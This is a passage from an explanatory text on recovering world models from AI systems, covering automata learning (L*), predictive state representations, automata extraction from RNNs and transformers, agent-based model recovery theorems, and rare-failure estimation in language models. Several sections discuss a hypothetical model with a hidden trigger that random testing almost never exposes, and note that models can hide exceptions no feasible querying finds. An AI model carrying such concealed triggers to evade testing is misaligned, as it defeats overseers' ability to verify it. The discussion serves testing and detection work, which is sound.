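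L\* compares answers exactly, so one wrong answer can add a state. Suppose the model wrongly answers "lit" after five presses. The row for four presses becomes (dark, lit) and no longer matches the row for one press. The rows for zero and three presses still match, but the rows one press later don't, so the learner adds a column and ends up with a fourth state. This extra state correctly describes a defect if the model always gives that answer, but it doesn't exist if the answer was a fluke. Video models raise a similar problem earlier, since two frames of the same situation rarely match pixel for pixel, and someone has to decide which differences count before comparing any answers.

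### When the answers are probabilities

Many world models predict several possible futures with different probabilities, so a table of fixed answers doesn't describe them. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) extends the idea to such models. It defines a test as a sequence of actions paired with observations, such as "press and see the lamp dark, then press and see it lit". The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if one takes those actions. The predictions for every possible test make up the interface.

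A predictive state representation is a small set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate all the others. Later researchers call these core tests. After a history $h$, the state is simply the list of their probabilities:

$$p(h) = [P(t_1 \mid h),\ P(t_2 \mid h),\ \dots,\ P(t_q \mid h)].$$

In the linear version, which the paper concentrates on, the prediction for any other test $t$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in this list, with weights $m_t$ that don't depend on the history:

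$$P(t \mid h) = p(h)\,m_t^{\top}.$$

After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the list can be updated without referring to anything hidden:

$$P(t_i \mid hao) = \frac{P(aot_i \mid h)}{P(ao \mid h)}.$$

Both probabilities on the right belong to tests that start from the old history, so both are weighted sums of the entries in the old list. A row in Angluin's table works in much the same way, except that the table's columns act as the tests and every probability is either 0 or 1.

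The paper's main example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the end. "Reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that resetting from the right-hand end gives a 1. Just after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. After one or two floats the chance is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and after five or six it is 0.3125. With more floats it keeps falling towards 0.2.

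No model that uses only a fixed number of recent steps can get all of these right, because the last reset may have happened before those steps. The usual solution is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which assumes a set of hidden states and tracks the probability of being in each of the five positions. A linear predictive representation also needs five numbers, but all five are predictions about observations. One is the chance of seeing a 0 after a float, which is always 1. The others are the chances of seeing a 0 on a reset now, or after one, two or three more floats.

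Most of the update after a float consists of moving these numbers along, since what was the prediction for a reset after one float is now the prediction for an immediate reset. Only the last number takes any arithmetic. If $r_i$ is the current chance that a reset after $i$ floats gives a 0, then

$$r_4 = 0.25 + 0.75\,r_2 - 0.0625\,r_0.$$

Just after a reset, $r_0 = 0$ and $r_2 = 0.5$, so $r_4 = 0.625$, which matches the 0.375 chance of a 1 after four floats. With nonlinear updates, two tests would be enough, because any two successive numbers in the falling sequence determine the next pair.

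Littman and colleagues proved that any environment with a finite POMDP has a linear predictive representation with no more tests than the smallest POMDP has states. They describe each test by a list of $n$ numbers, its chance of success from each of the $n$ hidden states. They start with short tests and extend them one step at a time, keeping a test only if its list isn't a weighted sum of the lists already kept. At most $n$ lists of $n$ numbers can be independent in this sense, so the search stops with at most $n$ tests, each at most $n$ steps long. The lists for all longer tests are weighted sums of the lists kept.

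The theorem shows that a description in terms of possible observations need not be larger than one in terms of hidden states. The construction starts from the hidden states, so it doesn't give someone outside the model a way to find that description. Littman and colleagues left learning the tests from data to later work.

Measuring the predictions can also take many trials. Some models output probabilities directly, but others, such as video models, produce only one possible future at a time, so a person has to repeat the question and count the outcomes. In the float example, a reset gives a 1 with probability 0.209 after 18 floats and 0.206 after 20. It would take well over 100,000 trials of each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Two histories can therefore be different states in theory but impossible to distinguish with any realistic number of trials.

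A predictive representation also leaves the earlier limit on counterfactual questions in place, because it contains nothing that isn't already in the interface.

### Why the equivalence query is hard

Running a network on a sequence answers the membership query for that sequence. Running the network isn't enough to answer an equivalence query, because confirming that a proposed machine is right means ruling out a disagreement on every sequence of every length. People who use L\* on a real system therefore have to replace the equivalence query with something weaker.

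The simplest replacement for equivalence queries is random sampling. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Angluin compared equivalence queries with Leslie Valiant's standard of "probably approximately correct" learning, which only requires a learner to have a high probability of being right about most randomly drawn cases. If a proposed machine is wrong on at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of sequences, the chance that it is right on all $N$ random sequences is at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$. For an error rate of 1%, 299 sequences bring this chance below 5%.

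The guarantee covers only sequences drawn in the same way as the sample. If a person tests the plain three-state lamp against Model C with random presses and waits, the two can differ on at most one sequence in 1,048,576. About 91% of the time, 100,000 random rollouts would show no difference. The three-state machine would pass as approximately correct, which it is for random use of the lamp, but it would still be an unfaithful account of Model C.

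Engineers face the same problem when they check whether a circuit or a communication protocol matches its design, which they call conformance testing. M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and Tsun Chow (1978) showed how to build a finite set of tests that settles the matter, provided one knows a maximum number of states for the real system. Suppose the proposed machine has $n$ states and the real one has at most $m$. Each test has a beginning that leads to one of the $n$ proposed states, a middle, and an ending chosen to tell the proposed states apart. The middles are all possible sequences of up to $m-n+1$ actions. With $k$ actions to choose from, the number of tests therefore grows by a factor of

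$$k^{\,m-n+1}.$$

The exponent follows from the splitting procedure used on Model B. If the system passes the tests, the endings alone sort its states into at least $n$ groups. If some group still contains states that behave differently, looking one action further ahead must split at least one group. There can't be more than $m$ groups, so $m-n$ further actions are enough to expose every difference. The remaining action in the exponent lets the tests check each transition of the proposed machine as well as each state.

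For Model C, $m$ is 24 and $n$ is 3, so the middles have up to 22 actions. With two possible actions at each step, there are $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, full-length middles. Because the lamp is visible at every step, they also cover the shorter ones. Running them from each of the three states takes about 12.6 million rollouts, which together catch any difference in a machine with up to 24 states. Trying every opening of 20 actions and then pressing once more would take only about a million rollouts, but that shortcut relies on knowing what kind of fault to look for.

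At 1,000 rollouts a second, 12.6 million would take about three and a half hours, so the procedure is practical for Model C. It would take about 149 days if the special opening had 30 actions, and more than 400 years if it had 40. Better tests can't remove this growth, because each rollout tries only one opening. Until a rollout tries the opening that leads to the catch, the model gives the same answers as one without a catch.

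With ten possible actions instead of two, the number of middles for 22 steps rises to $10^{22}$. Setting a maximum number of states is even harder. A latent state of 100 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, could in principle take $2^{1600}$ values, and someone who can only query the model may not even know the latent state's size. In practice, testers pick a small value for $m-n$. If the tests find no mistake, they can conclude only that the proposed machine is right or that the real one has more states than they allowed for.

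### Extracting machines from neural networks

Researchers have extracted finite machines from neural networks since the early 1990s. The early work dealt with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of activations after each symbol. This list is like the running memory in a world model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, compares this extraction work with current efforts to find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation.

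Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, combined this line of work with L\* by using the trained network as the teacher. Membership queries were easy because the network had been trained to accept or reject sequences. They answered equivalence queries by inspecting the network's internals.

Their method divides the space of possible activations into regions and treats each region as one state. A single sampled activation in each region determines where the next symbol leads. This gives a rough machine drawn from the network's internals, alongside the one that L\* has proposed from its answers. The method walks through both machines in step, trying shorter sequences before longer ones, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

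- The proposed machine and the network may give different answers to the same sequence, which makes that sequence a counterexample for L\*.
- One region may correspond to two different states of the proposed machine. The division is then too coarse, and the method splits the region with a support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds a boundary between two sets of points.

The method uses the regions to search for mistakes without trying every sequence, and it refines them only as far as it needs to. In a 2024 extended version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues report that extraction found sequences that apparently perfect networks misclassified. Extraction can therefore find faults that an ordinary test set misses.

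Agreement between the two machines doesn't prove that either matches the network, because the regions are an approximation. Suppose a recurrent version of Model C had very similar activations partway through its special opening and at the same point in the ordinary cycle. The method could place both sets of activations in one region and never follow the opening to its end.

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, pose an extra problem because they process a whole sequence together and have no list of activations to update after each symbol. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, describe the transformer as a black box, but their method uses an internal vector that the transformer computes for a marker at the start of the input. They build a recurrent model that imitates how this vector changes as the sequence grows, then apply the method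 of Weiss and colleagues to that model.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the regions then belong to the stand-in, not the transformer, so they use the transformer's own activations just before its output layer. They also extend L\* to networks with more than two possible answers.

| Method | Steps that use only answers | Steps that use activations |
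|---|---|---|
| L\* with random or conformance tests | All | None |
| Weiss and colleagues | Membership queries | Equivalence queries, through regions of the recurrent network's activations |
| Zhang and colleagues | The transformer's accept-or-reject answers | Building the stand-in from the transformer's internal vectors, then equivalence queries on the stand-in's activations |
| Adriaensen and Maene | Membership queries | Equivalence queries, through regions of the transformer's activations |

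All three extraction methods rely on inspection for the equivalence query, the step that pure querying handles worst. Someone with access only to a model's answers could copy the rest of the procedure but would have to use random sampling or conformance tests for that step.

Adriaensen and Maene tested their method on small one-layer transformers, trained on 10,000 sequences of 32 symbols. Two of their seven tasks were tiny worlds, each a row of two or three squares where each symbol means a step left or right. The transformer had to predict the current state after every symbol. They trained three networks on each task and tested them on sequences of 100 symbols. On the six tasks that transformers could learn, extraction recovered the exact target machine in 17 of 18 runs, usually in less than a third of a second. In the remaining run, the network had not learned the task well.

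These were easy cases for recovering hidden states, because the machines were tiny and each answer named the state. Someone watching the lamp, by contrast, sees only "lit" or "dark". Still, the cases show that the procedure can work on a transformer whose behaviour follows a small machine.

The seventh task was parity, deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, which is essentially the lamp with a cycle of two. The transformers learned it only for short sequences, and near the end of the long ones they were right 45.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Extraction still returned the perfect parity machine from two of the three networks. Averaged over all three, the extracted machines matched the networks' own answers only 49.6% of the time at those positions. The search had stopped while the sequences were still short enough for the networks to behave like parity machines.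 A person who trusted the result would have understood parity but been wrong about two of the networks, even though the method had used their activations.

Another experiment had the opposite outcome. Adriaensen and Maene trained each network only on sequences that belonged to its target language. Some of the languages need a rejecting state for sequences that have broken a rule and can never become acceptable, but no training example reached that state. For the language that allows only ones, the networks scored 0% near the end of the test sequences. The extracted machines lacked the rejecting state and matched the networks' answers 100% of the time, so they accurately described what the networks had wrongly learned.

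More recently, *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) adapts L\* to learn a state machine from visuomotor trajectories, which are records of what a system saw and how it moved. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that decoder-only transformers, the type used in most language models, can be translated into weighted automata. These are machines whose transitions carry numbers, so they can represent fixed answers and also probabilities, such as those a transformer assigns to the next word. The researchers did not try the translation on a real-world transformer because it would take too much computation, and they leave open how large an automaton would have to be to approximate one.

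## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Many agents never output a prediction. A robot trained by trial and error may take in a goal and a view of the room and return only its next movement. Its designers may not have given it a world model, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that such agents don't need one, because the world is its own best model. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain one. Someone could give the agent goals and work out, from its choices alone, how its environment responds to actions.

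### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. An action $a$ taken in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These transition probabilities stay fixed over time. Every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The full set of transition probabilities is the world model to recover.

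Suppose the button of the three-press lamp is loose and registers only 70% of presses. The states are the counts 0, 1 and 2, and the agent can see the count. A press in state 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise changes nothing.

A simple goal is to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a goal can also be a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

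The failure rate $\delta$ measures the agent's competence relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.25$ achieves it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that this bound holds for every goal up to depth $n$. It also assumes that the agent is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

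### How one action reveals a probability

To find out how often the button works, a person can offer the agent a bet on ten trials. In each trial, the agent returns to state 0, presses the button and sees whether the count goes up. The goal has two alternatives:

- Press first, then have the button work at most $k$ times in the ten trials.
- Wait first, then have it work more than $k$ times.

The agent cannot influence the trials, because each press in state 0 works with probability 0.7 regardless of what else the agent does. The most it can do is choose the more likely alternative, and its first action shows which one it chose.

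| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | wait |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | wait |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | press |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | press |

An optimal agent switches from waiting to pressing at $k = 7$, and 7 out of 10 is 0.7. In general, the algorithm works like this:

1. Choose a transition to measure, from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, a second action $b$ and a number of trials $N$.
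2. Offer the either-or goal for different values of $k$, and record only the agent's first action each time.
3. Find the smallest $k$ at which the agent starts with $a$, and call it $k^*$.
4. Estimate the transition probability as $k^*/N$. (The published pseudocode subtracts half a trial from $k^*$, which would give 0.65 here.)
5. Repeat for every other transition.

The agent never has to carry out the goals. If each question halves the range of possible $k$, the person needs about four questions for ten trials.

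The goals are written in terms of the states, so the person must already have a list of them. Angluin's algorithm, by contrast, discovers the states from the answers. The number of transition probabilities to estimate also grows quickly with the number of states. With five actions, it is 2,000 for 20 states and five trillion for a million states.

### How accurate the estimate is

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With $\delta = 0.5$, it can choose the worse alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the table, it could start pressing at $k = 6$, because 35% is more than half of 65%, or wait until $k = 8$. It could not start at $k = 5$, because 15% is less than half of 85%. The estimate is therefore 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

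The proof turns this into a general bound. If $X$ is the number of successes, the agent's choices just before and at the switch guarantee that $X \le k^*$ and $X \ge k^*$ each have a probability of at least

$$\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

For an optimal agent this is one half, so $k^*$ is a median of $X$. For other agents, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, keeps $k^*$ close to the expected number of successes, $NP$:

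$$|k^* - NP| \le \sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}.$$

Each trial adds two steps to the goal and the first action adds one, so $N$ trials need a depth of $n = 2N+1$. Dividing by $N$ and substituting gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate $\hat{P}$:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, this gives:

| Depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
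|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 501 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The agent in the last row may succeed only 1% as often as the best possible agent. Its choices still reveal the probability to within 0.10, provided it does at least that well on very long goals. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster than the bound, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term proportional to $1/n$.

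A recovered model may omit rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the estimate recovered from an optimal agent at depth 51 can be off by about 0.006, six times the probability itself. An agent could treat such a transition as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard.

### An experiment on agents that break the assumption

No realistic agent is competent at every goal up to some depth, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that were competent only on average. They randomly generated one environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in a given state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each record length, with records ranging from 500 to 10,000 random steps.

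The experiment used simpler goals than the proof. The full bet on 25 trials lists every possible order of successes and failures, more than 33 million sequences. The simpler version compares a streak of successes with a streak of failures. With the loose button, ten successes in a row have a 2.8% chance, two failures in a row have a 9% chance, and three have a 2.7% chance, so an optimal agent would bet on two failures over ten successes, but on ten successes over three failures. Those two choices imply that the button's probability of success is between 0.698 and 0.755.

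The average error in the recovered probabilities was:

| Steps in the agent's training record | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still worked well for the better-trained agents. Goals deeper than 50 helped little more, probably because the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. A record of 500 steps contains only about five examples of each action in each state.

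The agents were an easy case, however, because each one planned with an explicit world model. The algorithm used only their choices, so the experiment shows that it can recover a model that is known to be there. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent trained without a world model contains one.

### Why short-sighted agents reveal nothing

Richens and colleagues also proved that no such method exists for purely myopic agents, whose goals must all come true at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices can't be used to narrow down any transition probability. If it is asked to raise the lamp's count from 0 to 1 at the next step, it presses the button whether the button works 70% of the time or 10%, because it only needs to know that pressing is the best action, not how likely pressing is to work.

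The proof considers an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the agent's choices are compatible with every probability from 0 to 1. Longer goals avoid this problem because the agent's first action can serve as a bet on what a later action will do, which is impossible with a myopic goal because the attempt ends after the first action.

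### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. With such an agent, the person looks for the value of $k$ at which the agent becomes more likely to press than to wait. This requires $\delta$ to be below 0.5, because an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For a probability of 0.5 and 25 trials, the largest possible error is about 0.18 for an optimal agent, compared with 0.10 under the original theorem. At $\delta = 0.4$ it is about 0.28, compared with 0.13.

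For deterministic agents, Cifuentes proved that goals comparing two streaks are enough to recover the world model, and that the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$. The agent therefore needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

More surprisingly, the theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually complete all the trials without knowing where it is. It only needs to know the transition probability when it places its bet.

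This depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. For the ordinary lamp, the goals would have to be about the count, even though the agent sees only "lit" or "dark". The agent could achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it had, and anyone checking its competence would need to see the count. Cifuentes points out that if the goals mention only what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the transition probabilities. It is an open question how much we could then learn from its choices. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

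### Agents that adapt when the world changes

An earlier result concerns agents that keep one goal while their environment changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn its effects. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

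The theorem describes the environment as a network of variables, some of which the agent may not see. A change in the world sets a variable to a new value, shifts it or adds noise to it, and the agent knows which change has occurred. If the agent makes optimal decisions after every such change and every random mixture of them, we can work out from its decisions which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. This holds for almost all environments and covers every variable that affects how well the agent does. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered network grow in proportion to how far it falls short, and weak causal links may be missing.

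The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent's decision switches. Suppose one change makes treating a patient better than not treating, and another makes it worse. A person can vary the mix of the two changes until the decision switches. At that point both options have the same expected value, which gives an equation relating the unknown probabilities. Enough of these equations determine the whole network.

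The recovered network can be used to predict the effects of any intervention. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone are almost never enough for this. The network isn't always enough to answer counterfactual questions, however. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as diagnosis, though they expect it to extend further.

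Adapting to changes in the world requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a state consists of a room's temperature and a thermometer reading. An agent can pursue any goal if it knows how its actions jointly affect the two. If someone breaks the thermometer, the agent also needs to know that the temperature causes the reading and not the other way round. Richens and colleagues note that transition probabilities alone usually don't determine which variable causes the other.

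### Whose model the choices reveal

The method from the general-agents theorem recovers the environment's true dynamics. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem proves a world model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorem would apply equally to an enormous table that listed the right action for every history and goal, so the method gives no insight into how the agent works internally.

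It doesn't necessarily reveal what the agent has learned, either. Suppose an agent acts as if the loose button worked 90% of the time. It would start pressing only at $k = 9$, which gives an estimate of 0.9. This is a poor estimate of the real button, but the theorem allows for that because the agent is not very competent. At $k = 8$, it bets on an outcome with a 15% chance when it could have bet on one with an 85% chance.

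To treat 0.9 as a fact about the agent, we have to replace the assumption of competence with the assumption that the agent has its own model and that its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. The same algorithm and bound then apply to the agent's model. But an agent that had the right probability and made systematic planning errors could make the same choices, and we could not tell the two cases apart from these bets alone.

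Richens and colleagues compare their method with mechanistic interpretability, which looks for world models in a network's activations. Their method works without access to the weights, and the same algorithm applies to every agent that meets the assumptions. A probe has to be trained for each network, so it can be unclear whether the world model was in the network or in the probe. Probes also usually recover the current state, whereas this method recovers how states change. But an agent with a good world model and a poor planner may fail at too many goals for the method to work, while a probe might still find the world model.

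They also criticise a common interpretability test, in which researchers edit a supposed representation of the world and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. In their view, the test assumes that the agent behaves competently under interventions. By the 2024 theorem, such an agent must have a causal world model, so using the test to show that it has one risks circular reasoning.

The charge is fair if researchers assume the matching behaviour, but much weaker if they observe it, since the behaviour might not have changed as predicted. Richens and colleagues similarly defend their assumption that the agent is competent at many goals. Such competence also implies a world model, but they consider it a reasonable starting point because it can be measured.

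### Recovering a model from an agent's values

An agent's choice shows which option it prefers, but not by how much. Many agents also compute how strongly they prefer each option, using Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recover world models from Q-values in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. Their method needs more access than watching actions, because an agent that returns only its next action doesn't output its Q-values.

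The method uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the states it may lead to:

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\,[\,r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\,].$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $r$ is the reward for arriving in $s'$, $V$ is the value of continuing from there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Agents normally learn Q-values from experience of the environment. Letcher and colleagues take the Q-values, the rewards and the agent's policy as known and solve for the probabilities.

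Suppose that, for the loose button, arriving in state 1 is worth 10 to the agent and staying in state 0 is worth 4. If the agent values a press at 8.2, its world model must give the press a 0.7 probability of reaching state 1, because $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 8.2$.

Each goal gives one such equation, so actions with more possible outcomes require more goals. In a random environment, a person generally needs as many goals as there are states, unless each action can lead to only a few of them. If every action has only one possible outcome, one goal is enough for almost all reward functions, since the person only has to find the state whose value matches. The exceptions include a simple maze with a reward at the exit. Two squares equally far from the exit have the same value, so the person can't tell from the Q-values which of them a step leads to.

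In large environments, Letcher and colleagues start with a candidate model and adjust it to fit the Bellman equation as closely as possible, a procedure they call P-learning. They tested it on agents trained without an explicit world model, which the experiment on general agents had not done. One agent controlled a simulated two-jointed arm and had learned only to move its fingertip to four positions. Its Q-values were rather inaccurate, with an error of 0.57 on a normalised scale, but the recovered model had an error of only 0.00012. A new policy trained entirely inside that model could bring the joints to a target speed almost optimally, although none of the original goals involved speed. P-learning fits a model that makes the values consistent with one another, which may be why errors in the values had so little effect on the recovered model.

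Agents that performed better also yielded more accurate models. Across networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's performance and the error of its recovered model was −0.98.

A second test used a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. One agent trained on goals about position and another on goals about speed. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can learn nearly the same model. But the two models shared most of their errors, and those could have come from the agents or from the extraction procedure.

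## What a finite set of questions misses

A person who queries a world model sees some of its answers and has to guess the rest. The guess can be wrong even if every answer so far was right. The model may contain an exception that no query has triggered, or it may answer well about familiar actions and badly about unusual ones. Each answer may also look right on its own even though no single environment fits them all. Choosing queries carefully helps a lot with unusual actions and inconsistent answers, but much less with rare exceptions.

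### Exceptions that no query triggers

The earlier calculation for random sampling can also be turned into a bound on how often a model fails. If the model answers a small fraction $p$ of random queries wrongly, the chance of seeing no mistake in $N$ of them is roughly $e^{-pN}$, which drops to 5% when $pN$ is about 3. Someone who sees no failure in $N$ random queries can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that $p$ is at most about

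$$\frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a bound of 0.03% after 10,000 queries without a failure.

A random sequence has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of starting with the opening that sets off Model C's hidden catch, so the chance that 10,000 random queries include that opening is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.0095,$$

or just under 1%. The other 99% of the time, the person finds no failure and concludes that the failure rate is below 0.03%. This is true, since the real rate is about 300 times lower, but it gives no hint that the catch exists. A 95% chance of triggering it would take about 3.1 million queries. Each would also have to run on until the real lamp goes dark, because a jammed lamp looks normal while it should be lit.

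Like any guarantee from random sampling, the bound covers only queries drawn the same way, and anyone who knows the opening can make Model C fail every time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) argues that failures too rare to appear in training still matter, because an attacker may look for them and because people may use a system far more often than its developers tested it. A model that fails on 0.03% of queries would pass a test of 10,000 queries about 5% of the time, but would fail about 300 times in a million uses.

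Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain exceptions that no feasible amount of querying would find.

### Estimating what is too rare to sample

A person with some idea of where the failures lie can draw more queries from there and correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the chance of drawing query $x$ in normal use and $Q(x)$ is its chance in the test, then

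$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure at } x]\right].$$

The fraction gives less weight to queries that the test makes more common. For example, a person might suspect that Model C's opening is mostly presses and test it with sequences in which each action has a 75% chance of being a press. If the opening has 15 presses and 5 waits, they will hit it about once in 77,000 tries, and each hit will count as 0.073 of an ordinary one. If it has ten of each, they will hit it about once in 18.6 million tries, far less often than if presses and waits were equally likely.

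Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with methods that work from activations. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and kind of input. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the token.

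The two importance-sampling methods went beyond querying, since they used derivatives of the output to find input tokens that made the target more likely. The best activation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the activations just before the output layer for $n$ random inputs and splits each set into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the target. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. QLD can therefore estimate the target's probability without finding an input that produces it, but the estimate is unbiased only if the two parts vary independently.

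Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD, and both did better than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) has since complicated this ranking. Wu and Hilton's score was undefined for estimates of exactly zero, which were common, so they had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates with a measure that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, and so estimated their probability as zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

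Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that searches among activations in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those that pass a threshold for how close they are to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each threshold, so 20 stages that each pass half would give a probability of about one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the other. When underestimates counted for much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The staged method relies on a fitted distribution of typical activations, and it badly underestimated some probabilities where the fit was poor.

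Finding the opening one action at a time requires some sign of partial success. Model C's answers give no such sign until the opening is complete, but its latent state records how much of the opening has been completed. Someone who could read that part of the state and recognise what it meant could find the opening by trying both actions at each of the 20 steps.

Forecasting from answers alone has the same problem. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Jones and colleagues (2025) that measures how often each query in a small set produces an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the worst queries to predict what a much larger set would produce. This could work well for a language model that gradually becomes more likely to misbehave as prompts get worse, but Model C has no such gradient, so the method would have no trend to extrapolate.

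Methods that use the internals can sometimes do without sampled inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output by tracking how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. This was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, but only on wide networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. It is not yet known whether the method can handle the structure that training creates.

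Even a good estimate of a failure's probability may not reveal what triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Searching for an input with a particular hash would be hopeless, but one can easily estimate the hash's probability by treating the outputs as random. Someone could learn from such an estimate that Model C has a catch, but they would still need to know the opening to describe the model faithfully.

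### Actions the model has rarely seen

An agent that learns a world model from its own experience mostly sees the results of the actions it prefers. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how this affects the model's answers. DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at go, chess and shogi, chooses moves by planning inside a learned world model. This model predicts quantities that matter for choosing actions, including the reward at each step, rather than what the agent will see.

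He and colleagues trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and showed the agent everything it needed to know, as MuZero's design assumes. For a sequence of $h$ actions starting at time $t$, the researchers compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the environment would actually give:

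$$\text{error} = \left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,(r_{t+k}-\hat{r}_{t+k})\right|.$$

Here $r$ is the real reward, $\hat{r}$ is the predicted one, and $\gamma$ again makes later rewards count for less. Because the formula adds up the differences before taking the absolute value, an overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another.

When the agents followed their usual behaviour, the errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew as the sequences got longer. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error, in all three environments and throughout training. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agents settled into more fixed habits.

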